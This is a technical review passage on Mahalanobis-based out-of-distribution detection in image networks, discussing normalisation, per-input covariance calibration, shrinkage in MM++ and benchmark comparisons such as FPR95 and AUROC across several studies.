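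Complete normalisation may not be best for every network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) divides each feature vector $z$ by $\|z\|^\beta$, so $\beta=0$ leaves the features unchanged and $\beta=1$ gives them all the same length. With $\beta=0.5$, vectors of length 4 and 16 end up with lengths 2 and 4. The paper chooses $\beta$ from the geometry of the familiar features, without OOD images, and reports that this often beats both extremes.

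### Changing the matrix for each input

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* computes a different matrix for every test input. It normalises the features and takes their component $r$ in the residual space, which consists of the directions in which familiar features vary least. It then subtracts $rr^\top$ from the shared covariance. A standard identity gives the new squared distance from a class mean $\mu$:

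$$(z-\mu)^\top(\Sigma-rr^\top)^{-1}(z-\mu)=D^2+\frac{\bigl((z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}r\bigr)^2}{1-p},\qquad p=r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r$$

Here $D^2$ is the ordinary squared Mahalanobis distance. The paper aims to shrink the covariance in the direction of $r$ so that deviations there count for more. This happens only if $p$ is less than 1. If $p$ exceeds 1, the fraction is negative and the distance gets smaller.

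Suppose an input deviates from a class mean by 2 standard deviations in an ordinary direction and 0.5 in a residual one, and that $r$ equals the residual deviation. Then $p=0.25$, and the adjustment raises the squared distance from 4.25 to 4.33. If the residual deviation is 3 instead, $p=9$, and the squared distance falls from 13 to about 2.9. The adjustment then subtracts about 10.1, more than the 9 that the residual deviation contributed.

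In the paper's ImageNet tests, $p$ was far above 1, so the modified matrix was no longer a valid covariance. The paper does give conditions that keep the distance positive. The method's success in those tests more plausibly comes from suppressing variation in directions that are noisy for that input than from the paper's suggested explanation, greater sensitivity to the residual deviation, which can't be the cause there.

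Detection did improve. The table compares the FPR95 of the original detector, a version with normalised features, and the full method, averaged over six OOD datasets:

| Network and training data | Mahalanobis | With normalised features | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 47.6 | 18.9 | 14.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 58.1 | 35.8 | 30.0 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 27.1 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 80.6 | 60.4 | 51.8 |

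Normalisation accounts for most of the improvement in the DenseNets and the ResNet-50. Some of the rest comes from measuring the covariance around each class mean, as Lee and colleagues already did, because the normalised baseline appears to measure it around one overall mean. The dynamic adjustment alone changed FPR95 by less than 1.4 points in either direction. Confining the adjustment to the residual space then lowered the ResNet-50's FPR95 by about 9 points. No test combines normalised features and the within-class covariance without the adjustment, so the separate effects of the covariance and the adjustment remain unclear.

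### Shrinkage

*MM++* stabilises its shared covariance with the version of shrinkage that Ledoit and Wolf introduced:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shrink}}=(1-\gamma)\,\hat\Sigma+\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances, so $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance. The principal directions stay the same, and each eigenvalue moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the average. For example, a matrix with eigenvalues 2, 1 and 0 is singular. With $\gamma=0.1$, the eigenvalues become 1.9, 1 and 0.1, so the matrix has an inverse and its condition number is 19.

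Shrinkage makes the estimate less noisy but slightly biased. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula that computes $\gamma$ from the training features by minimising the expected squared error in the matrix entries, so choosing $\gamma$ requires no OOD images. The formula does not directly optimise detection, which depends on the inverse of the matrix.

*MM++* needs a stable covariance estimate because it joins the features of two layers into one long vector. Lee's detector adds up separate scores for each layer, so it misses features from different layers that are unusual only in combination. A diagonal covariance has the same problem with correlated features. MM++ always uses the penultimate layer and adds the earlier layer at which the features become most concentrated in a few directions. It normalises each layer's features before joining them, then fits one shared covariance to the joined vectors.

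These are the average results for a ViT-B/16 with ImageNet as the training data and five OOD datasets:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 87.3 | 56.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 89.8 | 46.9 |
| MM++ | 92.2 | 36.0 |
| X-Mahalanobis | 94.3 | 25.5 |

X-Mahalanobis, which had the best averages, combines scores from many layers and fine-tunes the classifier, so it is not purely post-hoc. Its figures come from its original paper, not a new test.

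In an ablation on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with unevenly sized classes, most of the gain over Mahalanobis++ came from shrinkage. Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 74.9%. Joining two layers and using the pseudo-inverse raised this to 76.1%, and replacing the pseudo-inverse with shrinkage raised it to 84.4%. But the OOD images came from ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures of familiar classes. Rejecting these images is useful for monitoring image quality, but a good classifier might still recognise some of them.

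### Where Mahalanobis scores stand

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on convolutional VGG-13 networks and fine-tuned vision transformers. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. For each setting, they looked for the group of scores statistically indistinguishable from the best.

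The two Mahalanobis scores were rarely in that group, although Mahalanobis++ beat the original in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformers. For VGG-13, scores based on the size of the logits did best when the OOD images resembled the training images. Scores that compare features with class means or decision boundaries did better when the OOD images were very different. For the transformers, the leading scores often measured how badly a PCA model reconstructs the features.

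The ranking differed at larger scale. Across ImageNet networks, Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the original Mahalanobis score was best in 6%. These results, from an independent group, agree with Müller and Hein's.

Training matters as well as architecture. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained VGG-13 with a loss that lets the network abstain for a penalty, the original Mahalanobis score joined the top group on some OOD data that was very different from the training data. They also cite a study of 56 ResNet-50 networks, trained on ImageNet with different recipes, which found that none of 21 detectors was best for every recipe. The ResNet-50 results above fit this pattern. Normalisation slightly hurt the standard network that Müller and Hein tested, but lowered FPR95 by 20 points in the calibration paper, which used different OOD images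 and possibly different weights.

Neural collapse may be part of the explanation. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that detectors tended to rank similarly on networks with similar degrees of collapse. They used this to choose detectors for a ResNet-18 from measurements on VGG-13 networks, and did better than any fixed choice. On ImageNet networks, however, the method was no better than picking the same number of detectors at random, so designers still need to test whether a Mahalanobis score suits a particular large network.

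### Fitting or training?

Fitting the Gaussians after training is much easier than training with them. It takes one pass through the training images, cannot reduce the softmax layer's accuracy, and works on networks that are too expensive to retrain. The covariance can't collapse during training because it is fitted afterwards, and a designer can switch to another kind of covariance in minutes.

Adding a class is easy too, because it only requires computing a new mean and updating the shared covariance. Lee and colleagues trained a network on half of CIFAR-100's classes, then added the others without retraining it. They plotted accuracy on the old classes against accuracy on the new ones and measured the area under the curve. The Mahalanobis classifier scored 41.3%, compared with 31.4% for a softmax layer retrained with a few stored images of each old class.

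The drawback is that the detector depends on features that were not trained to be Gaussian. Across Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the original detector's FPR95 ranged from 19.7% to 95.5%. Normalisation narrowed the range to 17.7–52.5%, which is still wide. A trained Gaussian layer can shape the features to fit the density, but it requires retraining, may reduce accuracy somewhat, and risks collapsing variances.

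FOOD and MAPLE each combine the two approaches. FOOD first fits Gaussians to a trained network, then fine-tunes them, while MAPLE shapes the features during training and fits the covariance afterwards.

The Deep-MCDD experiments come close to a direct comparison, because both methods use the same architectures and only the final features. In 16 of 18 tests, spherical Gaussians learned during training beat the Mahalanobis detector, which fits Gaussians with a shared covariance afterwards. But the networks were trained with different losses, and the Mahalanobis detector used neither normalisation nor its usual additions.

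FOOD can also be compared with the full Mahalanobis detector, since both papers used a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis detector had an average TNR95 of 84.4% over SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and LSUN when tuned on adversarial images. FOOD, which also makes its OOD examples from familiar images, averaged 87.4%. It was better on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN and worse on SVHN. The networks came from separate training runs, and the detectors differ in much more than their Gaussians, so the three-point gap is weak evidence about which approach is better. Tuning the Mahalanobis detector on real OOD images made a larger difference, raising its average to 91.8%.
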